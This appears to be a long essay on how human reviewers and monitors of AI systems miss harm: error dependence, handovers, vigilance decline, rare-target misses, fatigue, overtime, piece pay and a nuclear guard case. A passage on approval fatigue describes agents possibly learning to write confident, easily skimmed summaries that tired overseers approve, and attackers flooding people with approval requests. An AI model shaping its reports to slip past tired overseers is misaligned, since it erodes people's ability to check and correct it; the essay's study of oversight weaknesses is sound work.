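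Yang and Park's method makes the dependence between reviewers fairly easy to measure. The client gives the same harmful test items to two reviewers, one after the other, and looks only at the items the first reviewer missed. Suppose the first reviewers miss 100 of 1,000 items, and the second reviewers miss 37 of those 100 but only 10 per cent of harmful items overall. The degree of dependence is (0.37 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 30 per cent. The team of 125, with four harmful test items each per day, would finish 1,000 double checks in four days. If the test items are easier than real cases, the result will be too low, because the test will leave out the conversations that every reviewer would miss.

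### Where dependence comes from

Some of the dependence between two reviewers' errors comes from the cases themselves, and no staffing arrangement can remove it. A conversation in which a user asks ordinary questions about a neighbour's routine may look innocent to any reviewer, so both may pass it even if the client has carefully kept them apart.

The rest comes from what the reviewers share, such as a trainer who taught both the same wrong rule or a chatbot that both consult. If both have 72 seconds per conversation, both may stop reading before a threat near the end of a long one. And if the second reviewer can see that the first chose "harmless", agreeing is easiest. The NRC published a newer model of dependence in 2021 that starts from this kind of mechanism and examines how a first failure changes the next person's situation. For reviewers, a wrong "harmless" puts a reassuring label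 on the case before the second reviewer sees it.

Hiding the first verdict is the easiest remedy. Giving the second reviewer a different view of the case may also help. In Yang and Park's data, after adjusting for other differences, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two steps took place in different parts of the control display, though this comes from the same few students. In the Waymo incident in Austin, if a poor camera angle misled the agent who answered "No", a second agent looking at the same picture might well have answered "No" too.

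### Nurses who check each other's doses

Hospitals have used second checks for decades. Many require two nurses to check a child's medicine before one of them gives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these. Only 36 of the checks (1 per cent) were independent. In 92.5 per cent, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation.

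Double checks made no significant difference where the rules required them. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a check, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The estimate is this imprecise partly because only 231 doses went without a complete check. When nurses chose to do a check that the rules did not require, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower (5 to 46 per cent). Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a real doubt, and the colleague looks harder as a result. Nurses may also have had time to ask on quieter shifts, when they made fewer errors anyway. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

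Second checks did worse in simulated emergencies with children. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could still have caught, but none was caught. In 14 of these cases, nurses checked the step containing the error and approved it. Reviewers rarely work under that kind of pressure, but monitors may.

Wider reviews don't settle whether double-checking reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only 13 studies of considerably varying quality, ten of them observational. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* adds that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse hinder checking, and that a record of a completed check doesn't prove that anyone checked independently. Similarly, a vendor's dashboard showing that two people approved each conversation doesn't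 prove that they reviewed it independently.

Familiarity probably makes second checks less independent. A nurse who has worked beside a careful colleague for five years has good reason to trust her, and so less reason to recalculate the dose. Closeness helps two pilots talk to each other but makes them worse at checking each other independently. A settled crew is therefore better for work that people do together, such as running a control room, while a second reading is better done by a near stranger, ideally someone with a different trainer. The two reviewers can still talk once each has recorded a verdict.

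### What happens at a handover

In a handover, one person or shift passes open cases and knowledge to the next. The outgoing person decides which cases to mention, then explains their status, what remains to be done and what might go wrong. The incoming person asks questions and takes over responsibility. Mistakes can happen at each step. The outgoing person may leave out a case that seemed settled, or say "keep an eye on it" without saying what to look for. Both people may also leave thinking that the other will make a necessary phone call.

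Round-the-clock work needs handovers, and shorter shifts mean more of them. Hospitals had more handovers after they cut junior doctors' hours. With three eight-hour shifts a day, a case that stays open for 24 hours goes through three handovers. If each handover has a 5 per cent chance of losing an important detail, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one of them does.

The best-known attempt to improve handovers is I-PASS, a checklist and training programme for junior doctors. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats back the main points. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports results from children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Starmer and colleagues counted errors at each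 hospital for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then counted again for six months at the same time of year. The hospitals started in three waves between 2011 and 2013. The doctors had a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play and a computer module, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback.

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers took no longer, at about two and a half minutes per patient. Harm that nobody could have prevented hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100). A general change in the patients or the record-keeping would probably have moved that figure too, so such a change probably doesn't explain the improvement.

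The main weakness of the study by Starmer and colleagues is that it had no randomised control group. Each hospital served as its own comparison, and they acknowledge that this design can't definitively establish cause. Error rates didn't change significantly at three of the nine hospitals, although handovers improved at all nine. Two hospitals that began with more than twice the average error rate account for about two-thirds of the fall in errors, and unusually high rates tend to come down by themselves.

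Nearly half of the fall was in two categories, "other and multifactorial" errors and errors in taking a patient's history or examining them. The second category went from 43 errors to none, which is hard to attribute to better handovers. The nurses who collected the data knew whether the programme had started. The two doctors who then classified each suspected incident did not know, but they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.47, about the same as for the two reviewers in the earlier example who shared half their flags).

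A randomised trial of 18 ward teams at a Vancouver hospital, *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018), found no such benefit. Nine teams had a 45-minute training session, rules on which patients to mention, and a fixed time and quiet place to meet. They handed over about a third more patients to the night doctor, but errors affected 4.8 per cent of those patients, against 4.1 per cent for the other teams. With only 12 errors against eight, the trial could not have detected an improvement the size of I-PASS's. The training was also lighter than in I-PASS, and even with a fixed meeting time only 49 per cent of the trained teams' handovers took place face to face.

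Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that written handovers were still better 18 months after the training, but complications and readmissions did not change significantly. *Daily handover in surgery* reviewed 41 studies and found only two randomised trials. Structured handovers clearly make people pass on more information. They probably also reduce errors, but it is uncertain by how much.

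Handovers are less dangerous than they look in observational data. In one analysis of 313,066 adults who had major surgery, death, readmission or major complications within 30 days affected 44 per cent of patients whose anaesthetist handed over completely to another, compared with 29 per cent of the rest. Long, difficult operations are the most likely to outlast an anaesthetist's shift, which could explain part of that gap. *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022) describes a trial at 12 German centres that randomly assigned patients to a handover or none, and Links Medicus (2022), a digest of medical research, reports that it found no difference in those outcomes. An incoming anaesthetist can see the patient and the instruments, and is probably fresher. A human monitor who takes over a running AI system is in a similar position if the screens show what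 the system has been doing.

### Queues, time zones and testing rounds

No published study appears to measure how crew familiarity, second checks or handovers affect error rates among people who oversee AI systems.

Most reviews need no handover because they end once someone has judged the conversation, but the most important cases do. For example, ten minutes before the end of a shift, a reviewer might read that a user plans to hurt his brother on Friday, and send the case to the client. A note with only "escalated, awaiting reply" would give the next reviewer almost no information. A note that followed I-PASS would include how serious the case is, what the user wrote, who still has to answer, and what to do if nobody has answered by Thursday. I-PASS ends with the receiver summarizing the handover, which is hard for people who work alone at home and whose shifts never overlap. A vendor could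 ask the incoming reviewer to write the summary and have a team leader compare it with the original note. A client could check whether this works by planting test cases just before a shift change and counting how many the next shift follows up.

Time differences delay decisions on doubtful cases. If reviewers in Nairobi and the client's policy staff in San Francisco both work from nine to five, their hours never overlap. In summer, the San Francisco staff start work at seven in the evening Nairobi time, so a question sent from Nairobi at ten in the morning goes unread for nine hours, and the reviewer sees the answer 23 hours after asking. If the answer is another question, a second day goes by. Reviewers who have learned this may stop asking and decide doubtful cases alone. A policy specialist working Nairobi hours would remove the wait, and so would giving a local team leader the authority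 to decide.

Red teams hand over work between rounds of testing, which are often weeks apart and sometimes run by different vendors. If the first team finds a request that gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, the next team needs the exact wording, the version of the model and the number of attempts it took. Without these details, the next team can't tell whether the fault is gone or they just failed to reproduce it. They also need a list of the attacks that failed, which is easy to leave out because a report of faults has no obvious place for it.

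A new team that reads its predecessor's notes first will tend to look where the predecessor looked and miss the same faults. The client can get a fresh search and still use the notes by having the new team attack the system for a few days without them, write down what it finds, and only then read them and retest the old faults. If each team finds ten faults and only two are on both lists, there are probably many more that neither has found.

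## Overtime, fatigue and distressing material

A handover loses information, but it also brings in someone fresh. People get worse at spotting trouble during a long watch, towards the end of a long shift and after several nights of too little sleep. Even when fresh, they tend to miss things they almost never see.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before he began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a dial whose pointer moved one step every second, and press a key when it jumped two steps, which it did twelve times in each half-hour. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Volunteers who alternated half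 an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse.

The workers in Antananarivo who watched French shops for thieves had much the same task as Mackworth's volunteers, since a theft lasts only a few seconds. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes such watching from screening, in which an image stays on the display until the person moves on. Reviewers do screening, so a reviewer whose mind drifts can reread the material if the quota allows it. The vigilance decrement is therefore mainly a problem for monitors.

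Monitors may do badly from the start if problems are rare enough. In a simulation of security guards watching several cameras, people missed about 45 per cent of threats when only two occurred in two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), a trade-press item. Two events per session are too few to show whether people got worse over time.

Waymo's remote assistants avoid the problem because they answer questions instead of watching cars, but they can only help when the car's software detects that it needs help.

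### Rare harm

Reviewers miss more when harm is rare, even with unlimited time to look. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers search images for a target and varied how often one was present. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. That paper also lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, road hazards, baggage X-rays and medical images.

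Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were no less prone to this shift than novices.

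The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which often means that small studies with weaker results were not published. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked usable data. Few experiments used a prevalence below 1 per cent, so the research provides little direct evidence about a queue where one conversation in 1,000 is harmful.

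A higher threshold for flagging can look like an improvement. Suppose the careful team in the earlier example could still tell harmful conversations from harmless ones equally well, but became more reluctant to flag them and missed 30 per cent of the harmful ones instead of 10. Its false flags would drop from 999 a day to about 120. The client would welcome that drop but would not notice the ten additional harmful conversations missed each day.

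The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. None of the radiologists reported noticing, and the extra cases only raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in their normal work and 12 per cent in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed at work, seven were found by all six radiologists in the session.

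The two settings differed in more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. The false alarm rate was 20 per cent at work and 27 per cent in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. Combined with the miss rates, these figures give a d′ of about 1.4 at work and 1.8 in the session, so a higher threshold may not explain all of the extra misses. Phone calls and colleagues also interrupt radiologists at work. A client could run the same experiment on its reviewers with seeded test items, and would learn more from that than from studies of mammograms.

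How rare each type of harm is also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players screen luggage for 78 banned items. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. They were playing for fun, so the exact figures mean little for professionals. But reviewers may become good at catching harassment while missing the rare conversation about a biological weapon, and a single miss rate for all harm would hide the difference.

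Caruso and colleagues estimate that the threshold rose by almost one more standard deviation when people were told after every case whether they were right, presumably because nearly every message confirmed that the case was harmless. Reviewers who never hear how their cases turned out may therefore be less affected by the rarity of harmful cases than volunteers in a laboratory.

Reviewers may also become stricter as harmful material becomes rarer. In a 2018 paper on prevalence-induced concept change, the psychologist David Levari and colleagues asked people to reject unethical proposals for scientific studies. As unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject proposals that they would have accepted before. Judging whether a joke is harassment is similar to this task, while finding one threat in a long conversation is more like looking for a gun in a suitcase. Rare harm might therefore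 cause the same reviewer to miss threats in long conversations and raise false alarms in borderline ones.

Inattention may be part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on images, either 10 or 50 per cent of which contained targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missing rare targets that Wolfe's group tried in the laboratory, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection was breaking up long stretches of cases with few targets with bursts of cases that had many targets and feedback, and it also raised false alarms. Such bursts seem to work on professionals too. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained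 airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), airport screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags, of which only the fourth had many weapons. They detected weapons better in that set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement lasted into the fifth.

### Answering by habit

People who judge similar cases for weeks may begin to repeat the same answer without much thought. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues looked for this in a labelling project at a South African university (*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, 2026). Three native Setswana-speaking students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to tell. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets, and the software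 recorded the time of every label.

The students' agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, two students gave the same tweet the same label about 94 per cent of the time at first and 68 per cent at the end. Runs of the same label grew from an average of about 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, though the trend was clear for only two of the three students.

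The runs of identical labels are weak evidence of boredom. Even a student who labelled randomly ordered tweets perfectly would produce runs averaging about 1.6, given the final mix of labels in the dataset. A batch with somewhat more negative tweets would raise that to 1.7 or 1.8. Runs of five or more became more common in the later batches, but a change in the mix would also cause that.

Time between labels predicted agreement much better. When all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, kappa was 0.98, and when more than a day passed between the first and last label, it was 0.65. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time interpret borderline cases similarly. The students may also have sometimes sat together and talked while labelling the 901 tweets they completed within a minute of one another, though the software hid their labels from each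 other. Most of these tweets were in the early batches, soon after the students had discussed their disagreements in training, so part of the decline may be due to the effect of training fading.

The researchers noticed that the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and that the students spread the last batch over a month. Outsourced data workers who fit reviewing around another job, as many do in Egypt, face similar competing demands.

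Speed did not predict agreement. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine, but the sharpest drop came early, while agreement was still high. This makes speed harder for vendors to use as a warning of fatigue, because people also get faster as they get better.

People who monitor AI agents are more tempted to answer by habit. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending payments, and it may ask a person's permission before some of them. If nearly all the requests are fine, approving them without reading is nearly always right and saves a lot of time. The resulting inattention is called approval fatigue.

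In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people's oversight of AI agents gets worse over time for two reasons. People stop doing the underlying work and gradually lose the skill needed to judge it. Developers may also train agents on people's approvals, and agents would then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. The position paper presents no new data. Its evidence comes from research on earlier automation and from recent studies and personal accounts of people writing and coding with AI, so the second reason in particular is still a hypothesis.

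Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that agents act, whereas search engines return results for the user to evaluate, and that following a plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging one page.

There is some evidence that users adapt to fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell AI agents, regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users more often let agents act without asking, but also interrupt them more often. Those users may have learned to save their attention for the steps that matter, or they may be interrupting agents that have gone wrong in ways they could have prevented. The numbers of approvals and interruptions can't settle this, because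 they don't show how many harmful actions got through.

These findings concern people who supervise their own agents and want the job finished. A vendor's monitor has no stake in the task, which should make it easier to refuse requests, unless the vendor pays per request handled. Attackers may also flood people with requests until they stop reading them, according to Google DeepMind work described in the Singapore document.

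### Where overtime comes from

Suppose a client wants one monitor at a desk day and night. A week has 168 hours. A full-time employee may spend only about 28 of 40 paid hours at the desk in an average week, because holidays, sickness, breaks, training and meetings take up the rest. Covering the desk would therefore take about six full-time employees.

Now suppose turnover is 100 per cent a year and the vendor takes eight weeks to replace someone. On average, each post has somebody in it for 52 weeks and then stands empty for eight, so about 13 per cent of posts are empty at any time. The remaining staff have to work 15 per cent more, which raises their desk time from 28 hours to about 32. The general rule is that

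extra work = yearly turnover × replacement time in years

At 20 per cent turnover, the extra work would be only 3 per cent. If recruits also need four weeks' training before they can work alone, replacing someone takes 12 weeks, and at 100 per cent turnover the extra work is 23 per cent.

These averages understate the strain on small teams. When one of the six leaves, the other five must each spend almost 34 hours a week at the desk. If a second leaves before the first replacement arrives, the remaining four need 42 hours each, not counting breaks or training. The vendor can lighten their load by cutting something else, and training is usually the easiest to cut.

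Overtime also makes people leave. Suppose turnover would be 100 per cent if nobody worked overtime, and each 1 per cent of extra work raises it by two percentage points. The first 15 per cent of extra work then raises turnover to about 131 per cent, which leaves more posts empty and creates more overtime. Turnover eventually settles at about 144 per cent, with 22 per cent extra work. If each 1 per cent of extra work raised turnover by 6.5 points or more, it would never settle, and the vendor would have to leave the seat empty at times or bring in people from another project. Nobody has published the real sensitivity for AI monitors, so these figures are only illustrative. Faster recruitment reduces overtime directly and also reduces the departures that overtime causes. In this example, halving the replacement time from eight weeks to four lowers extra work from 22 to 9 per cent.

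Independent contractors rarely work overtime in this sense, because the vendor brings in more of them instead. Their fatigue comes from other work. An Egyptian data worker who has a 40-hour job and spends the survey's average of 12.3 hours a week on the platforms works more than 52 hours a week, and neither the vendor nor the client can see that total.

### Long shifts and lost sleep

The best-known study of overtime and errors in hospitals is *The Working Hours of Hospital Staff Nurses and Patient Safety*, by Ann Rogers and colleagues (2004). For four weeks, 393 American nurses kept logbooks, recording 199 errors and 213 near errors over 5,317 shifts. They were about three times as likely to make an error on shifts of 12.5 hours or more as on shifts of about eight hours. Working past the planned end of a shift raised the risk, however long the planned shift was.

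A 12.5-hour shift gives a nurse about 50% more time to make an error, which can't explain a threefold increase. Hard days might explain some of it, because an emergency both keeps a nurse late and makes mistakes more likely. The nurses also reported their own errors, and exhausted people may fail to notice some of theirs, which would make long shifts look safer than they are.

*Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003), by Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker, combined studies of workplace accidents and injuries. Accident risk in the twelfth hour of a shift was more than double the average for the first eight hours. Risk was also about 30 per cent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and it rose over successive night shifts.

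| Shift in a row | Accident risk, night shifts | Accident risk, day shifts |
|---|---|---|
| First | baseline | baseline |
| Second | 6% higher | 2% higher |
| Third | 17% higher | 7% higher |
| Fourth | 36% higher | 17% higher |

A vendor that needs 48 hours of night cover from one person can schedule four 12-hour nights, which include the dangerous late hours of a long shift, or six eight-hour nights, which add a fifth and sixth night. It can avoid both risks only by employing more people. Folkard and Tucker also describe a car factory where accidents doubled over each two-hour stretch between breaks, which fits Mackworth's results surprisingly well for such different work.

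Accidents at work are only a rough guide to how often tired reviewers miss things, because a tired machine operator gets hurt through slow reactions as well as poor judgement. Laboratory research on sleep is more relevant. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues restricted volunteers to eight, six or four hours in bed a night for two weeks and tested their attention and memory every day. By the end, those on six hours did about as badly as people who had missed a whole night's sleep, but felt only slightly sleepy. A vendor that relies on reviewers to say when they are too tired to work may therefore miss some whose performance has dropped.

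Fatigue was one of many failings behind the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured about 180. Operators restarting a tower after maintenance pumped liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the operator at the control panel had worked 12 hours a day for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night. Two of his senior colleagues had worked 33 and 37 days in a row. BP had no policy limiting such schedules.

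The investigators thought fatigue was probably one reason the operators didn't realise the tower was overfilling. But the gauge was also wrong, an alarm failed to sound, the night shift had left a poor handover note, and a single operator was running three units, so a rested operator might have missed it too. The schedules show how overtime builds up. Restarting a refinery takes more work than running one, and only trained people can do it, so the same few people came in every day for a month. A vendor could easily schedule its staff the same way in the month after a big product launch.

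### Hour limits at nuclear plants

Since 2009, US nuclear plants have had to limit working hours for people in jobs that affect safety, including operators, security guards and many maintenance workers. The limits are based on a person's duties, so they also cover contractors who do the same work. Covered workers may not work more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 or 72 in any seven days. They must have at least ten hours off between shifts, or eight in some shift changes, and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days.

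Those limits alone would allow very long weeks, so the rules also require days off. Operators on 12-hour shifts must average at least two and a half days off a week over a period of up to six weeks. A plant may instead keep everyone's average to 54 hours a week. The limits are looser during the first 60 days of a maintenance shutdown, when plants need the most labour. A plant may also waive them for safety reasons, but only after a supervisor assesses the person face to face.

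The Texas City schedule, at 84 hours a week, would have broken the 72-hour limit in its first week. But the limits prevent exhaustion, not ordinary tiredness, and as with requalification, every US plant has them, so there are no plants without them for comparison. They also work only because a plant knows how many hours its workers have worked. A vendor could count its own employees' hours, but not the hours a contractor spends reviewing for two other vendors at the weekend.

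### When trainee doctors worked shorter shifts

The first good trial of shorter shifts supported them. In 2004 Christopher Landrigan and colleagues published an experiment in the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. They randomly assigned first-year trainee doctors to either a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, or a new one that limited shifts to about 16 hours. Observers followed the trainees and recorded 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the new one. However, the new schedule also divided the work of three trainees among four, so each had less to do.

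Landrigan's later trial, ROSTERS, published in 2020, found the opposite. Six children's intensive care units each tried two schedules, one with shifts of 24 hours or more and one with shifts of at most 16 hours. Trainees made 79.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the long shifts and 97.1 on the shorter ones. After allowing for differences between hospitals, the error rate was 53 per cent higher on the shorter shifts. Shorter shifts had a higher error rate at three of the hospitals, a lower rate at one and a similar rate at two.

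The most likely explanation is workload. The hospitals mostly did not hire enough extra doctors to fill the gaps, so each trainee on the shorter schedule looked after an average of 8.8 patients instead of 6.7. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the shorter shifts no longer increased errors. This doesn't prove that workload was the cause, because they made the adjustment after the trial and workload was not assigned at random, but the 2004 trial also supports this explanation.

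Two other trials compared whole training programmes. FIRST (2016) assigned 117 American surgical programmes to the standard rules, which limited first-year trainees to 16-hour shifts, or to flexible rules with no limits on shift length. Both groups kept an average limit of 80 hours a week. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1 per cent died or had a serious complication under the flexible rules, compared with 9.0 per cent under the standard ones. iCOMPARE (2019) made a similar comparison in 63 programmes for hospital physicians and found that deaths within 30 days were no worse under flexible rules, within a margin of one percentage point.

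Senior doctors and nurses correct many of a trainee's mistakes, which helps explain these results and makes deaths a poor measure of errors. The flexible rules also offset some of the harm from tiredness, because fewer surgical trainees in the flexible group said they had handed over a patient in the middle of an active problem (32 per cent against 46 per cent).

These trials compare shifts of 16 hours with shifts of 24 or more, and both are extreme by the standards of other jobs. Reviewers are more likely to work eight to 12 hours, and the nurses' logbooks and accident records are better evidence for shifts of that length. The finding about workload is the most useful one for vendors. Suppose reviewers work 12-hour shifts and judge 600 conversations each, at 72 seconds apiece. If the vendor cuts shifts to eight hours without hiring anyone, and the client still expects the same number of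 conversations, reviewers would be less tired but would have only 48 seconds for each conversation, a third less than before.

### Distressing material

Some reviewers and red teamers spend their shifts reading descriptions of abuse, suicide and violence. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red teamers face a particular risk because they help create the material. A red teamer may have to write as a white supremacist would, coax the system into agreeing, record its output and start again.

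Pendse and colleagues take most of their evidence about red teamers' distress from other settings. Among US veterans, those who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than others who had seen similar amounts of violence. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. The stress was weaker but measurable when the character communicated only in text, the version most like a chatbot. Direct evidence comes from interviews by Zhang and colleagues, in which red teamers reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and guilt. Pendse and colleagues also note that red teamers in an early Anthropic project felt positive about the work, though they may have done less of it or found it easier to stop.

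Content moderators have been studied for longer. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing content more often were more distressed. They report that "only 93.1%" had moderate to severe distress, but the odd use of "only" suggests a mistake, so the figure needs checking against the original survey. The link with exposure is more credible, although a single survey can't rule out that distressed people remember more of what they saw. Such surveys also miss people who are off sick or have already resigned, who may be the worst affected.

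In 2023 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported that about a fifth of the staff at a Barcelona contractor that moderated content for Meta were on sick leave for psychological reasons. If a fifth of a team is away, the rest have to work 25 per cent more hours to cover for them, and they see 25 per cent more of the material that made their colleagues ill. Former moderators often say they left because of distress, but vendors don't publish how many people leave for that reason.

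No published study appears to measure whether distressed reviewers miss more harm, though the lost sleep probably has some effect. A reviewer who dreads certain conversations may stop reading as soon as one turns nasty, and so miss anything worse that comes later. One who is constantly on edge may flag too much. Red teamers may avoid subjects that upset them, which would probably go unnoticed because the report to the client would list the faults they found but not the attacks they never tried.

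The amount of distressing material reviewers see depends on the queue. Sifting the queue so that harmful conversations are less rare also exposes reviewers to more of them. The full-time reviewer who met two a week in the unsifted queue would meet 80 a day in the sifted one. The reviewer would probably catch a larger share of them, but would have a much worse job.

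## What changes when the work is done by a contractor

Inexperience, exhaustion and distress also make a client's own employees miss harm. A vendor's reviewers might do worse even with the same tenure, hours and training, because the vendor may pay them by the case and because they risk losing the job if they admit a mistake. They may not know what the work is for. Two firms would still share responsibility for the result, and the client would still see the work mainly through the vendor's reports.

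### Paid by the case

The Brazilians who judged posts for Meta earned ten US cents a post, or about $4 an hour at 40 posts an hour. Suppose passing a post takes one click, while flagging it takes three more minutes because the worker must choose a category and write a note. The worker could judge two more posts in that time, so each flag costs them 20 cents in lost pay, and workers will tend to pass doubtful posts. A worker who skims can also earn far more than one who reads to the end.

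Paying by the piece doesn't always lower quality. The economist Edward Lazear reported in 2000 that when Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, switched from hourly pay to a rate per windscreen, output per worker rose by 44 per cent without a fall in quality. Customers' complaints identified the installers who did a bad job, and those installers had to redo the work without pay. Reviewers of AI systems usually lack this check, because a missed threat doesn't usually lead to a complaint.

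An hourly wage with a quota has a similar effect if the vendor dismisses people who fall behind. Clients also set quotas for their own employees, but outsourcing probably makes volume matter more, because a vendor can easily bill for finished cases and neither firm knows how many threats the reviewers missed.

Some workers stop doing the job properly. Cox found that several contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do their work. One told him that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". A contractor who admitted using AI shared an apparent dismissal letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor who sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose told him that at other times they chose at random without paying attention. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*,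 this person added that it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse".

All of these people were anonymous, and nobody has counted how many contractors behave this way. The internal documents Cox obtained confirm the ban on AI but not the number of dismissals. Employees presumably use chatbots for dull work too, so being a contractor may not be the cause.

A safety reviewer who stopped reading would probably pass every conversation, because answering at random would flag half of the harmless ones and attract attention within a day. Harmful test items planted among the real conversations would soon expose this. A reviewer who normally misses 10 per cent of harmful cases would miss three in a row only once in 1,000 tries, so three test items are usually enough to catch someone who reads nothing. Telling a 10 per cent miss rate from a 20 per cent one takes 86 of them. A reviewer who pastes conversations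 into a chatbot is much harder to catch, because the chatbot will probably find most of the test items. The client then pays for human judgement and gets an AI's, which may well miss the same conversations as the software the reviewer is supposed to check.

Firms can also wrongly accuse contractors of using AI. In its documents, OpenAI tells the contractors who check others' work to avoid AI detectors, which it describes as unreliable, and to look for an overall pattern of warning signs, such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Suppose 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and the checkers catch 80 per cent of them but wrongly accuse 2 per cent of the rest. They would accuse 400 people who used AI and 190 who didn't. Mercor says it removes people immediately once it has confirmed that they used AI, so the number of innocent people it removes depends on what it counts as confirmation.

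### Asleep at Peach Bottom

Fear of reporting helped to hide a serious problem at Peach Bottom, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Exelon ran the plant, and the Wackenhut Corporation supplied the guards. On four occasions between March and August 2007, a guard filmed colleagues who were inattentive, and apparently asleep, in the ready room, where guards wait when they are not on patrol. Guards there may read, eat or relax, but they must be able to respond to an attack at once. The films showed ten guards from one team, and on 12 March five of them were inattentive at the same time.

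A former Wackenhut security manager had warned the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, that same month. He wrote that guards were exhausted from overtime and 12-hour shifts, napped for ten minutes or more, and relied on colleagues to wake them for radio checks. He said they were afraid to report it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later traced what happened to his warning.

The NRC passed the complaint to Exelon but left out that guards were waking each other and that the writer had suggested watching the area where they waited. Exelon's two investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards. They did not interview Wackenhut's managers or any guards from the team in the films, and they did not visit the ready room. They reported that the plant had good safeguards, including random radio calls, an order to stand up about every 15 minutes and at least two visits from a supervisor per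 shift. The NRC accepted this and closed the file on 22 August. Less than three weeks later, a television reporter called to say he had a video.

NRC staff had thought that, of these safeguards, only random radio calls were likely to catch a sleeping guard. But according to the warning, guards woke each other to answer the radio. The NRC relied on Exelon, Exelon relied on its procedures and a few interviews, and the guards had good reasons to keep quiet.

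The guard who made the films told a supervisor about them in June. Other supervisors then told him to stop bringing cameras into the plant, and in September he lost his access, officially because of concerns about his trustworthiness and breaches of procedure. Guards told NRC inspectors that they had not reported such problems because they feared the consequences. In April, when Wackenhut investigated misconduct in a different team, several guards lied at first. More thorough questions might therefore have achieved little, and NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) says it is doubtful that closer scrutiny of Exelon's answer would have changed the outcome.

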